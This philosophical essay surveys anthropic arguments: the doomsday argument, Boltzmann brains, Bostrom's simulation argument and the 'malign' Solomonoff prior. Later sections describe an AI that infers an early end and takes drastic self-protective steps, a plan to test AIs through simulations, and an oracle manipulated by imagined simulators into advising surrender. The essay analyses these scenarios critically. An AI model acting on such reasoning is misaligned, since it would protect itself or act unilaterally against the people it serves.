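About 109 billion people have lived so far, and the doomsday argument treats that number as evidence about how many people will ever live. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today come near the middle of all humans in order of birth. If it lasts long enough to settle other planets, we are among the first, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie concluded that humanity's future is probably shorter than we would otherwise think.

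### Two hundred billion people, or two hundred trillion

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets out the argument with two possible futures. In the short one, 200 billion people ever live, and in the long one, 200 trillion do. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans past and future as the reference class, your birth rank (your place in the order of births) is equally likely to be any number from 1 to the total. Any particular rank near 100 billion has a probability of 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one, so learning that you have such a rank multiplies the odds of the short future by 1,000. Someone who gave the short future a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 99%, and someone who gave it 1% should now give it 91%.

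The argument's data are births that have already happened, not forecasts. Future people appear only in the hypotheses, where they lower the probability of those data. This is a legitimate way to include the future in a Bayesian calculation. The disputed step is the claim that a hypothesis with N people gives your birth rank a probability of 1/N.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion without comparing hypotheses. If we live at a random moment in our species' lifetime, there is a 95% chance that we are in neither the first 2.5% nor the last 2.5% of it. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott estimated that we will last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

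*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) answers with a parable in which a teacher tells a student that living at the exact centre of history would be as strange as living at either end. The teacher is therefore 95% confident that the number of people still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or countless trillions. If our place in history is a random draw, this interval is as valid as Gott's, so an interval alone shows very little. Lacki considers the Bayesian version more robust because its factor of 1/N, where N is the total number of people who ever live, doesn't depend on the choice of interval. Starting from a prior proportional to 1/N, Lacki finds that the chance of the total reaching a given N is roughly the number of people so far divided by N. For 200 trillion people, that is about 1 in 1,800.

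### Were you more likely to exist in the longer future?

The Dutch philosopher Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss the best-known reply, which Olum develops. A future with more people in it offers more chances to be one of them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), this adds a factor of N, which cancels the 1/N from the birth rank:

P(N | birth rank) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

The probability of a short future therefore goes back to whatever we thought it was from studying asteroids and wars.

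*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches the same result by treating everything true of a person as one piece of data. Suppose Alice has birth rank k. The probability that the person born at that rank has Alice's other properties is tiny, but it doesn't depend on how many people come later. Her rank therefore rules out only totals smaller than k. If we left the rank out of her description, she could be anywhere in the sequence, so the probability would gain a factor of N, the total number of people. Putting the rank back in brings a factor of 1/N, which cancels it.

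Olum tests the two views on a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom say you should be 99% confident of heads, and Olum says 50%.

Each answer is right for a slightly different experiment. In the first, the experimenter fills the rooms at random from a huge pool of volunteers. Being picked at all favours tails by 100 to 1, and your low room number favours heads by 100 to 1, so you end at 50%. In the second, the experimenter promised you a place however the coin landed, and only your room is random. You learn nothing about the coin from being there, so the low number leaves you 99% confident of heads. Olum thinks birth is more like the first experiment, because the experimenter can promise places to at most ten people,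 and if the coin lands tails the other 990 can't reason as you do. To apply the second experiment to real life, you would have to assume that the world was bound to contain you. The first doesn't match real life exactly either, because people don't exist as candidates before they are born.

Olum's examples of what else the doomsday argument implies seem more damaging. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova that would harm the Earth without killing everyone, and we firmly resolve to colonise space if and only if it explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total number of people by 1,000, the doomsday argument cuts the chance of the explosion from 90% to under 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us. Olum adds that supporters accept that the argument fails when both outcomes really happen, as in the many-worlds interpretation of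 quantum mechanics, so humanity's prospects would depend on how we interpret the theory.

A LessWrong post, *Solving the Doomsday argument*, traces the dispute to two different questions. Suppose short and long futures are equally common across many universes. The first question is what share of all the people with birth rank 108.5 billion live in universes with short futures, and the answer is half. For the second, suppose a time traveller picks one human at random from each universe, and we keep only the universes where that person has birth rank 108.5 billion. Nearly all of those have short futures. If a time traveller had picked you at random from all of history, the second question would apply, and you would have reason to expect a short future. Otherwise the first seems closer to our situation, because we already know roughly what our rank is.

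### The presumptuous solipsist

Lacki rejects both assumptions. SIA would have us start out believing that a galactic future is at least 10^20 times as likely as extinction in 2100, and he points out that nobody reasons this way. He objects that SSA penalises every hypothesis with many distinguishable observers, wherever and whenever they live, by a factor that can exceed 10^40. If astronomers reported a civilisation spread across a galaxy, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a hoax would force us to conclude that scientists were conspiring to deceive us. Lacki argues that this reasoning, taken to its limit, leads to solipsism.

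Suppose you give one chance in a billion to being the only conscious being, and the alternative is a world of 100 billion people. Multiplying each world's probability by 1/N, where N is the number of people in it, makes solipsism about 100 times as likely as the alternative.

Under Solomonoff induction, removing 100 billion people from the world shortens the locator by at most about 37 bits. As the earlier example of the traffic jam suggests, a program that produces your experiences without a world behind them would probably need far more than 37 extra bits. The charge therefore works against someone who combines SSA with a high prior for solipsism, but much less well against a predictor that counts the bits a program needs to produce the data.

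This reply does not apply to the doomsday argument. The short and long futures share the same past, so both predict our records equally well, and neither needs a longer description to account for something the other already explains. Only a difference in their locators can make one more probable than the other.

### The same choice in bits

Nobody knows what the shortest locators are, so the following calculation is an illustration. It uses two locators mentioned earlier, one that picks you from a list of everyone who ever lives and one that states your birth rank.

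Picking out one person from a list of N equally likely people takes log₂ N bits, which is about 37.5 bits for 200 billion people and 47.5 for 200 trillion. A birth rank near 100 billion has 37 binary digits, and the self-delimiting code adds 13 bits.

| Locator | Short future | Long future | Odds shift towards the short future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw from everyone who ever lives | 37.5 bits | 47.5 bits | 1,000 to 1 |
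| Birth rank | 50 bits | 50 bits | none |

The even draw reproduces the doomsday argument exactly. The birth rank gives the same answer as SIA, though without any bonus for large populations.

A Solomonoff predictor adds up the weights of both. If the instructions for the two locators were equally long, the even draw would have much more weight because its addresses are shorter, and the combined shift would be about 850 to 1. But a program that draws evenly must first count everyone who will ever live. It has to run the simulated history to the end and detect that no one else will be born before it can look up the address. If humanity never dies out, the count never finishes and the program prints nothing.

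A program's running time doesn't affect its weight in the universal prior, but the extra instructions add bits to the program, which lower its weight. If they take 10 more bits than the instructions for the birth rank, the shift falls from 850 to about 6.5. If they take 20 more, the shift is about half a per cent. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, and recognising the end of a species seems likely to take at least that many.

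Locators that ignore later generations therefore seem more likely to dominate. Coordinates in space and time also work without counting people, and they don't require a definition of "human". But the conclusion isn't secure, because it depends on a difference of ten or twenty bits. We could build a universal machine with a short instruction for "choose evenly from the complete list", and on that machine the doomsday shift would return, along with the strange power over supernovae.

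The two locators also handle chance differently. Suppose random bits on the input tape decide whether an asteroid hits the Earth in 2500. A program that finds you by birth rank can print your record before reading those bits, so the predictor still treats them as fair coin tosses and its forecast matches that of physics. A program that draws evenly from all people has to read the bits first. It then gives more weight to outcomes in which everyone dies early, because your share of the weight is larger when there are fewer people.

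A comment under *Solving the Doomsday argument* raises a harder problem. In a big enough universe, some civilisation will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3 degrees above absolute zero when it is really 30, because every measurement happens to go wrong in the same way. We also measure 3 degrees, and we want to conclude that this is the real temperature in our universe. The commenter worked through most of the known approaches and found that the ones supporting this conclusion also favour universes in which civilisations die young.

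Coordinate locators seem to avoid this, because they favour universes densely filled with people who have your exact data. People misled by a long run of bad measurements are extremely sparse, so these locators disfavour the 30-degree universe. Later generations don't have your data, so they don't change that density, and the locators don't penalise universes with long-lived civilisations. The commenter anticipated a similar solution, which compares universes within the same large volume, and objected that a volume extending far enough into the future would fill up with Boltzmann brains.

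### An AI that finds itself early

In a version posted on a forum in 2025, the reasoner is an AI. If the number of AI systems keeps growing exponentially, each system today is extremely early in the sequence. An AI that accepted SSA would be 95% confident that the total will be less than twenty times the number so far. Exponential growth would pass that limit in under five doublings, so the AI would expect AIs to stop appearing soon. It might then take drastic steps to protect itself or to prevent a disaster for which it had no other evidence. A person can avoid a similar conclusion by not counting AIs as observers, but that is less natural for an AI to do.

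The 95% figure is correct as a success rate over the whole sequence. However many AIs there will be, at least 95% of those who bet on the twenty-fold limit will win, and the losers will all be among the earliest. But an AI that knows it is roughly the millionth needs to know how often the millionth AI is followed by more than 19 million others, and the overall success rate doesn't determine that. In the locator picture, specifying a serial number or a date takes the same number of bits however many AIs come later, so the AI has no reason to expect an early end unless even draws dominate.

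### Brains assembled by chance

A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement, with memories of a life it never had. This is extremely improbable at any given moment, but some cosmological models predict that the universe will last so long after the last stars have gone out that such brains will form over and over. If so, nearly all the brains that ever have your present experience would be Boltzmann brains.

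In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) break the standard argument into two steps. First, we accept on ordinary scientific evidence that we live in a universe where almost all brains with our experience are Boltzmann brains. Second, we divide our belief equally among all those brains and conclude that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains.

Cosmologists test models against this problem. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) puts the number of ordinary observers in a history like ours between 10^11 and 10^124, then works out how short a repeating cosmic cycle must be for these observers to outnumber the Boltzmann brains.

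Saad's *Lessons from the Void* distinguishes three objections to theories that predict a universe full of such brains. Such a theory may lead to scepticism, because if it is true, you are probably deceived about almost everything. It may be unstable, because accepting it undermines the evidence for it. Or it may make a false prediction, because most random brains would have disorderly experiences and yours are orderly. All three objections need assumptions from outside physics about which physical systems are conscious. The first two also need the equal division of belief. The third is the most like an ordinary scientific test, because it compares an actual observation with the theory's prediction.

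### Carroll and instability

The physicist Sean Carroll relies on the second complaint. If astronomy convinces you that you are a Boltzmann brain, your conclusion implies that you have never done any astronomy, which removes your reasons for believing it. Carroll calls this "cognitive instability". He concludes that we should give any model dominated by such brains a starting probability so low that no evidence could make it believable.

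The instability is real, but when two steps lead to a conclusion that undermines itself, either step could be wrong. Carroll rejects the cosmology and keeps the equal division. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) argues that the same standard, applied consistently, would disqualify the standard cosmological model, which fits current observations well. That seems a lot to give up for a rule about how to divide belief.

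Dogramaci and Schoenfield make a sharper objection. They point out that if you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses, you can learn that most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains without any instability. Yet they prove that, given one plausible extra premise, equal division keeps the probability that most of these brains are Boltzmann brains below one half, whatever evidence you collect, even on the supposition that you are ordinary. Instability can't explain this result, because there is none once you suppose that you are ordinary.

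They call this result absurd. A defender of equal division could reply that if most of your duplicates were Boltzmann brains, it would be very surprising to find that you weren't one, so supposing that you aren't one counts heavily against such a universe. The result may therefore trouble only people who already doubt equal division, but it shows that Carroll needs a different reason for his low prior.

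### Can something so far in the future matter?

Carroll had also suggested that a possible instability in the Higgs field might be welcome, because it would destroy our universe before Boltzmann brains could outnumber ordinary observers. In *Zombies*, the physicist Jacques Distler (2013) called this "plainly nuts". He wrote that a transition billions of years from now can't affect anything we measure today, and he thought the doomsday argument contained the same kind of mistake.

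The argument for Boltzmann brains, like the doomsday argument, treats future observers as part of a hypothesis, and the dispute is about what probability that hypothesis gives to our present evidence. A far-future population could change that probability without any influence travelling backwards. Distler is right that nothing in the far future acts on our instruments and that a future brain isn't an observation, but the argument doesn't depend on denying either point. His objection works only if we also reject the rule by which the future population changes the probability.

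He gives a better argument in the comments under the post. A typical Boltzmann brain falls apart almost at once. If ε is its chance of lasting another microsecond and δ is your initial probability of being ordinary, then after n microseconds your probability of being a Boltzmann brain is

P_n = ε^n (1 − δ) / (δ + ε^n (1 − δ))

If you start with a one-in-a-trillion probability of being ordinary, and ε is one in a million, the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain falls to a half after two microseconds and to one in a million after three.

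This works for a predictor that keeps a reliable record of its past. But a person has only present memories of having survived, and a Boltzmann brain formed this instant would have the same memories. So someone who worries about Boltzmann brains can restart the calculation at every moment.

The physicist Mark Srednicki, who had studied the problem with James Hartle, replied differently in the same discussion. Suppose two cosmologies start at 50% each, and in one of them a million Boltzmann brains share your data for every ordinary observer who does. If you consider yourself equally likely to be any of these observers, your chance of surviving the next microsecond in that cosmology is about one in a million. When you do survive, the cosmology's probability drops from 50% to about one in a million. If you had put 99% on being an ordinary observer, it would drop only to 49.7%.

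Our survival therefore counts against the combination of a crowded cosmology and an equal division, but it does not show which of the two to reject. Carroll rejects the cosmology, and Distler rejects the division. Srednicki leans towards Distler's choice but sees no compelling argument for either. His point seems correct, and it applies to any attempt to refute the crowded cosmology from our survival alone.

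### How likely is your evidence if you are a Boltzmann brain?

Dogramaci and Schoenfield answer the second step with Bayes' rule. Let E be all your evidence:

P(Boltzmann | E) / P(ordinary | E) = [P(Boltzmann) / P(ordinary)] × [P(E | Boltzmann) / P(E | ordinary)]

They assume that you were justified in thinking yourself ordinary before you heard of modern cosmology, so the first fraction on the right is tiny. If it were 1 in 100, the evidence would have to be 100 times more probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer to bring you to even odds. It is actually less probable for a Boltzmann brain, because your particular orderly experience is one of far more possibilities. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be coherent enough to represent a real place, whereas a random brain could experience anything, including an endless jumble.

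If evidence means facts about our surroundings, such as "here is an apple", the comparison is even more lopsided, because a Boltzmann brain is most likely surrounded by empty space.

They also consider a more specific hypothesis, that you are a Boltzmann brain with exactly these experiences. Your evidence does support that, just as seeing a cup of coffee supports the hypothesis that you are hallucinating one. But when evidence supports one claim, and that claim supports another, the evidence need not support the second claim. On a roulette wheel, the news that the ball landed on 1 or 2 supports "2 or 3", and "2 or 3" supports "3 or 4", yet the news rules out "3 or 4". Similarly, your evidence can support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe can make it more likely that you are one, even if your evidence doesn't make it more likely that you are one.

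The reply succeeds in showing that learning cosmology gives you no new reason for scepticism, but it uses a starting point that someone like Carroll wouldn't grant. If you give a crowded universe a 10% chance before looking at any evidence, and you divide belief equally, your prior for being a Boltzmann brain is about 10%, because you would almost certainly be one in that universe. To keep that prior tiny, you have to either give crowded universes almost no chance, as Carroll does, or refuse to divide belief equally. Dogramaci and Schoenfield take the second option, which they defend separately, and the Bayesian calculation then follows easily.

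### Do Boltzmann brains need long locators?

Solomonoff's prior might provide the unequal division without anyone having to assume it. A brain in the remote future has an enormously long address, because just writing down the date takes more digits than anyone could print. Each such brain therefore gets a minute weight, but their total weight could still be large because there are an enormous number of them.

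A better argument starts from the fact that the locator weights within one world add up to at most 1. Suppose your record is a million bits long and random fluctuations produce every record of that length equally often. Then about one brain in 2^1,000,000 has your record. As long as the locators don't select brains by their contents, all the Boltzmann brains with your record should together have a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000), however many exist. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the record the same probability.

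Suppose that the laws of physics, an ordinary locator and all the accidents of your life take 900,000 bits. (Both figures are invented.) The ordinary observer then outweighs all the Boltzmann brains by a factor of 2^100,000, in the same way that the 90% hypothesis outweighed the fair coin on the bus record. This is Dogramaci and Schoenfield's likelihood argument expressed in bits, except that the low prior for being a Boltzmann brain now comes from program lengths. A change of machine that shifted those lengths by even a few thousand bits wouldn't reverse the result.

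*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that the Boltzmann brain problem isn't really about cosmology, because without some preference for orderly hypotheses we would have to think ourselves Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none. With a universal prior, observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains still believe they are ordinary. If so, the number of Boltzmann brains that a cosmological model predicts is no reason to reject it.

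This calculation doesn't apply to a locator that does select by contents. A program could work out your record from ordinary history, search the distant future for a random brain that matches it, and continue with whatever happens to that brain. Compared with the ordinary program, it needs only the extra instructions for the search and for when to switch. If those took 50 bits, it would start with 2^(−50) of the ordinary program's weight, which is very little but far more than 2^(−100,000). This is the grue problem again, because both programs output the same record up to now. That record is overwhelming evidence against your whole past having been noise, but only the prior counts against the noise being about to begin.

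### Müller's unembedded patterns

The physicist Markus Müller holds that you are the pattern your copies share, and he goes further by applying this view to Boltzmann brains. In *Realism about the external world*, a 2026 debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, he defends a view he calls algorithmic idealism. On this view, you are at each moment a *self state*, an abstract pattern with no location that includes your experiences and memories, and a law acts directly on this pattern. If you are in state x now, the chance that y comes next is whatever a universal method of induction would predict. In the simplest version, states are finite bit strings, and the chance of the next bit comes from the rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior.

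These assumptions don't include an external world, but something that looks like one emerges. If a computable pointer tracks a pattern like yours in some computable world, then with probability at least 2^(−K) your chances will converge to the ones that world predicts. K is the length in bits of the shortest program for those predictions. This minimum probability is higher for simpler worlds, but for a program of 1,000 bits it is only 2^(−1000).

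On this view, asking whether you are an ordinary brain or a Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or your right. To predict what happens to you next, Müller divides possible continuations into those typical of ordinary life and those typical of a Boltzmann brain, such as a sudden flood of radiation as everything disintegrates. He argues that the ordinary ones have a much higher total probability given x, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains.

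Müller accepts an odd consequence: watching what happens to a Boltzmann brain can tell an observer almost nothing about what comes next for the pattern it encodes. Suppose an ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain both encode your present state. An outside observer would expect very different things to happen to the two brains, so the probabilities of what comes next for the pattern itself can't match both expectations. They match those for the ordinary brain, and Müller calls the Boltzmann brain a "probabilistic changeling".

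The inequality is plausible for a long, orderly record, and a Solomonoff predictor would make the same forecast without the metaphysics. Idealism adds the claim that these numbers are real chances of what you will experience, not just sensible degrees of belief. That claim is a postulate, and Müller himself says nobody else could directly check it. McQueen objects that the law is unclear about what moves from one state to the next. Selves could be basic things that exist alongside the states, or they could emerge from patterns of states, and he argues that neither option works.

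The argument also leaves out most Boltzmann brains, which vanish at once and have no next experience. Müller considers only those that stay intact a little longer, and his rescaled probabilities assume that there is always a next bit. His inequality compares different ways your experience might continue, but it gives no probability that your experience will stop.

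## Does the prospect of future simulations make it likely that we are in one?

Someone could deliberately use a computer to simulate a person with your memories, which a Boltzmann brain would have only by chance. If later civilisations simulate their own past often enough, most people who seem to be living in the early twenty-first century will be living in a simulation. In 2003 Nick Bostrom developed this idea into what is now called the simulation argument.

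### Bostrom's argument

As Carlsmith (2022) explains in *A Stranger Priority*, Bostrom starts from two assumptions. A good enough simulation of a brain would have conscious experiences, and a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of such simulations with a tiny part of its resources. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
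2. Almost no mature civilisations put a noticeable share of their resources into simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The reasoning uses a simple fraction. Let f_p be the share of civilisations that mature, f_i the share of those that want to run ancestor simulations, and A the average number that each of these runs. The simulated share of people with experiences like ours is then

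f_sim = f_p · f_i · A / (f_p · f_i · A + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. There are then 100 simulated histories for every original, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Since A could be far larger than a million, f_sim can be low only if f_p or f_i is close to zero.

The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had early populations about as large as those that don't. Carlsmith shows that it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose one civilisation has 10 people in its early history and later simulates that history 1,000 times, while another has a billion early people and simulates nobody. The formula gives 99.8% as the share of people who are simulated, but the actual share is only about one in 100,000.

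The last step is a rule for counting observers, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing suggests that your own experiences are more or less likely than theirs to be simulated, your probability of being simulated should be x. Bostrom can accept this without believing that we are simulated, because the first or second claim may be true instead. He originally suggested dividing belief evenly among the three possibilities, and in 2008 he tentatively put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

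### Data, hypothesis or prior?

The test for arguments from the future sorts the premises as follows.

| Premise | What it concerns | How it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Computers have become vastly more powerful. | The past | As data |
| Mature civilisations run many ancestor simulations. | Partly our own future | In a hypothesis |
| A simulated brain can be conscious. | The nature of minds | In a hypothesis |
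| You are equally likely to be anyone with experiences like yours. | Counting observers | Through the prior |

Computers have been getting faster, which supports hypotheses on which they keep getting faster. Those hypotheses may predict that our descendants will run simulations, but the prediction adds no evidence beyond the past speedups. If we are in a simulation, it runs on a computer that someone has already built, not one that our descendants will build. Our own future matters to the argument only as a guide to what civilisations generally do.

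The prospect of future simulations may be a poor guide to whether we are in one. If our world is simulated, what we learn from our computers is about the physics of the simulation, which may differ from the physics outside it. Carlsmith calls this the self-undermining objection, and it resembles Carroll's complaint about Boltzmann brains. A related objection is that Bostrom's argument is selectively sceptical, since it relies on what we have learned about computing but not on the equally ordinary evidence that we live in an unsimulated world.

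Carlsmith thinks these objections may be answerable but prefers a version of the argument that avoids them. If you know only that you have experiences of twenty-first-century life and that most people with such experiences are simulated, you should be confident that you are simulated. Carlsmith argues that adding the rest of your evidence, while still supposing that most such people are simulated, shouldn't change this. This version needs no estimate of anyone's computing power, so it depends entirely on the counting rule.

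It is hard to limit where that rule applies. Carlsmith imagines a world in which most people with experiences of an early stage of history are simulated squid-people with tentacles for arms. He argues that you can't give much credence to being an unsimulated human in such a world, even though you can see that you aren't a squid-person. As in the doomsday argument, the existence of people you know you are not makes a hypothesis less probable.

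### Two lives with the same record

Suppose one hypothesis describes an unsimulated life and another describes a perfect simulation of it. Both give your observation string the same probability, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. Seeing a news broadcast of engineers switching on the first ancestor simulation doesn't change that ratio, because the broadcast appears in both the life and the simulation. The broadcast may still raise the total probability that you are simulated, by ruling out worlds in which nobody ever runs such simulations.

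Imperfect simulations are easier to test for. If the simulators visibly interfered on one day in a thousand, the chance of seeing nothing unusual for twenty years would be about 1 in 1,500. Twenty uneventful years are therefore good evidence against simulators of that kind, but no evidence against simulators who never interfere or who will only start later.

Müller identifies you with the pattern that the two lives share, and concludes that shutting down a simulation generally does not end the lives of the people in it. Solomonoff induction does not imply this, because it still counts the programs in which a simulated record stops.

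### Counting copies in bits

Under Bostrom's rule, if there are a million simulated copies of you, the odds are a million to one that you are a copy rather than the original. In Solomonoff induction, a program that simulates the copies must also specify which copy's record to print, and this makes the program longer and lowers the weight each copy gets.

Suppose that 2^N simulated copies share your observations and run on computers in one building. Let G be the number of bits needed to specify the outer world and find the building. Picking out one copy inside takes N more bits, so each copy has a weight of 2^(−(G + N)). Adding them up gives

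2^N · 2^(−(G + N)) = 2^(−G)

If R is the number of bits that specify your unsimulated life, including its world and its locator, the odds that you are simulated are 2^(R − G) to 1, regardless of the number of copies.

For example, suppose the building is in the same universe as the original. Hutter roughly estimated that finding one person on Earth takes 111 bits, and we can suppose that finding the building takes 121.

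| Number of copies | Odds of being a copy, counting heads | Odds of being a copy, counting bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| About a trillion | A trillion to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

If the building took only 101 bits to find, the last column would show 1,024 to 1 in favour of being a copy, again in every row. The simulators would therefore shift this predictor's odds more by building somewhere easier to specify than by adding computers.

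The result depends on the building's address staying the same length as the number of copies grows. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a comment by Wei Dai that describes a case where it doesn't. A civilisation that has colonised its universe makes a trillion full-size physical reconstructions of a planet. If the reconstructions obey the same laws as the original, and pointing to any one of them takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, together they outweigh the original by a trillion to one.

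The two calculations are compatible. A trillion planets take up a trillion times as much room as one planet, and finding a region that large takes about 40 fewer bits, so G falls by about 40. A trillion copies packed onto one shelf would lower G by much less, because they take up far less room.

### Simulators who don't know you

The simulations considered so far have all contained copies of you. But a civilisation interested in its past would usually have to guess who lived then, and it might simulate 2^N different people, only one of whom happens to have your record. Only that person's locator prints your data, and its weight is 2^(−(G + N)). In this case, simulating more different people lowers the probability that you are one of them.

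An unsimulated world would also have produced you as one of many possible people, so we have to compare the chances of producing you under each hypothesis. Suppose the accidents of your life had a probability of 2^(−900) under the laws of physics. Simulators who ran the same laws from the same beginning would produce your life equally often, so specifying those accidents would take 900 bits under either hypothesis. But if the simulators filled gaps in their records with guesses, and those guesses gave your life a probability of 2^(−940), specifying it would take 40 more bits under the simulation hypothesis.

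Good guesses are difficult for the same reason that it is difficult to fake the state of a gas. Suppose a gas was released from the corner of a box long ago. Its particles now look randomly scattered, but only a tiny fraction of scattered arrangements could have come from that corner, so an arrangement made up today would almost certainly not be one of them. Making up the state of ten minutes ago and running it forward would hardly help. To match the real probabilities, the simulators would have to start close to the beginning.

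This counts against one scheme for protecting humanity from a hostile AI. If people survive in some possible histories, they could later simulate many such AIs and reward those that spared their makers. An AI that expected this might spare us in case it was being tested. But the survivors would have had a different AI or none, so they would have to spread their simulations over a vast range of designs. Picking out this AI among them would take extra bits, which it could count against the hypothesis that it is in a simulation. Defenders of the scheme say that pointing to an AI inside a simulation takes no more bits than pointing to one on Earth, which is right if the survivors simulate exactly this AI.

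### A short cut through a simpler universe

The calculation can also favor a simulation, because the outer universe may be simpler than ours. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates this with an invented programming language called python^10. It is ordinary Python, except that you must type every letter and digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is therefore to type "exec" the long way, which takes 40 letters, and put a normal Python program in quotation marks after it.

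In the same way, the shortest program for your observations might run another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how many bytes it would take to specify such a universe. On a convenient machine, the rules take about 4 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve fits into 8 bytes, and that an instruction for reading off the output takes about 2. Rounding up, Xu arrives at 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Hutter guessed 20,000 bytes for our own physics.

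The 128 bits specify only the outer universe, so these figures don't show that the detour is shorter. The program must also find our world among everything that universe's inhabitants simulate. If they ran every possible world, and ran each as often as its program length suggests, picking out ours would take about as many bits as writing down our physics directly. The detour saves bits only if the inhabitants have some reason to simulate worlds like ours much more often than that.

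### The malign prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano suggested such a reason. The inhabitants might want to influence anyone who uses the universal prior to make decisions. The argument that the prior is "malign" in this sense is roughly as follows.

1. People use M to predict something important and intend to act on the forecast. In an example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the bits to be predicted are those that a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year.
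2. M includes short programs that run whole universes. In some of these, intelligent beings evolve and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings discover that their physics is very simple. They infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in M, and that their own actions can affect what M predicts.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read as output, such as one particular cell in the Game of Life, and take control of those parts.
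5. They simulate other worlds to find out where people consult M, and write the data from those worlds into the output. Because the data are correct, the programs that run their universe survive every update.
6. When the important forecast comes, they write whatever bits will lead to the decision they want.

For step 6 to matter, these programs must have a fair share of the weight compared with programs that simulate our world directly. Xu thinks they might, because the beings can specialise. They care only about worlds whose people use a universal machine on which the beings' own universe has a short program. Xu puts the fraction of such worlds at between one in a million and one in a billion. The beings also care only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Ignoring everything else lets them raise the probability they give to the remaining cases by a factor of between a billion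 and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. These are guesses, and 40 bits is small compared with the uncertainty in every other length involved.

Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, finds a more convincing advantage in the locators. M doesn't require observations to come from a mind or a measuring instrument, so they could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A direct program must therefore use bits to locate a planet with life, then a particular sensor attached to a particular brain or robot. Beings who want to sway decisions look only at decision-makers, so a program that describes their outer universe can omit most of those bits. It is shorter than the direct program if the outer universe's laws take fewer bits than it omits. Wyeth isn't sure whether they do.

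A review published under Xu's post tells this as a story. Wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. She soon understands the world's physics, but it doesn't explain why she is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The hypothesis that simulators chose her point of view explains this very well, so she starts to serve them. According to the reviewer, the problem would affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. If so, the fact that no one can compute M offers little protection.

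### Matolcsi's oracle

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes the same danger without using Solomonoff induction. In the paper's scenario, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. An alien civilisation demands territory, and people ask the oracle how likely it is that in ten years their President will approve of having gone to war or of having given in.

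By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the oracle reasons that a short simulation of an oracle at a turning point takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated cases for every real one. It concludes that the simulators would be civilisations that want to influence real oracles, and that their values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. Such simulators would show a satisfied President to an oracle that recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one to an oracle that recommended war. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender is more likely to please the President, and humanity hands over the planets.

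The aliens have enslaved a farmer's family. The farmer objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks most situations like its own contain only an oracle and its inputs. The two can share everything they know about the world and still disagree, because each counts the observers in situations like their own.

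Matolcsi sees the malign prior as the form this argument takes in an infinite universe, where comparing numbers of simulations makes no sense and the weights have to come from something else. If we count observers, simulators gain weight by running many simulations, which favours those with large computers. If we weight each moment by the length of its description, a single simulation may be enough if it runs in a simple universe at a place that is easy to specify. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same. That seems right about their structure, but the calculation for copies shows how much the weights matter, since a trillion extra simulations decide the question under the first rule and may change nothing under the second.

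### Objections

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a million bits and then starts misleading its user must specify when to switch, which should make it longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. The same extra length kept the weight of the grue hypotheses small. Xu answers that the program needs to contain only simple laws and a starting pattern, because the plan to predict correctly and then interfere develops inside the universe they produce. This answer works if such plans arise without further instructions, which no one has shown.

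The beings also can't see the output tape, so they have to guess which cell or region of their universe the machine reads, if it reads any. Most guesses will be wrong, and each wrong guess reduces their weight, though they could use many likely channels at once. Xu also reports Christiano's reply to a similar worry, which is that the direct program has the same difficulty, because a camera on Earth is an extremely obscure place to read the state of a universe from, and its builders weren't trying to make it easy to find.

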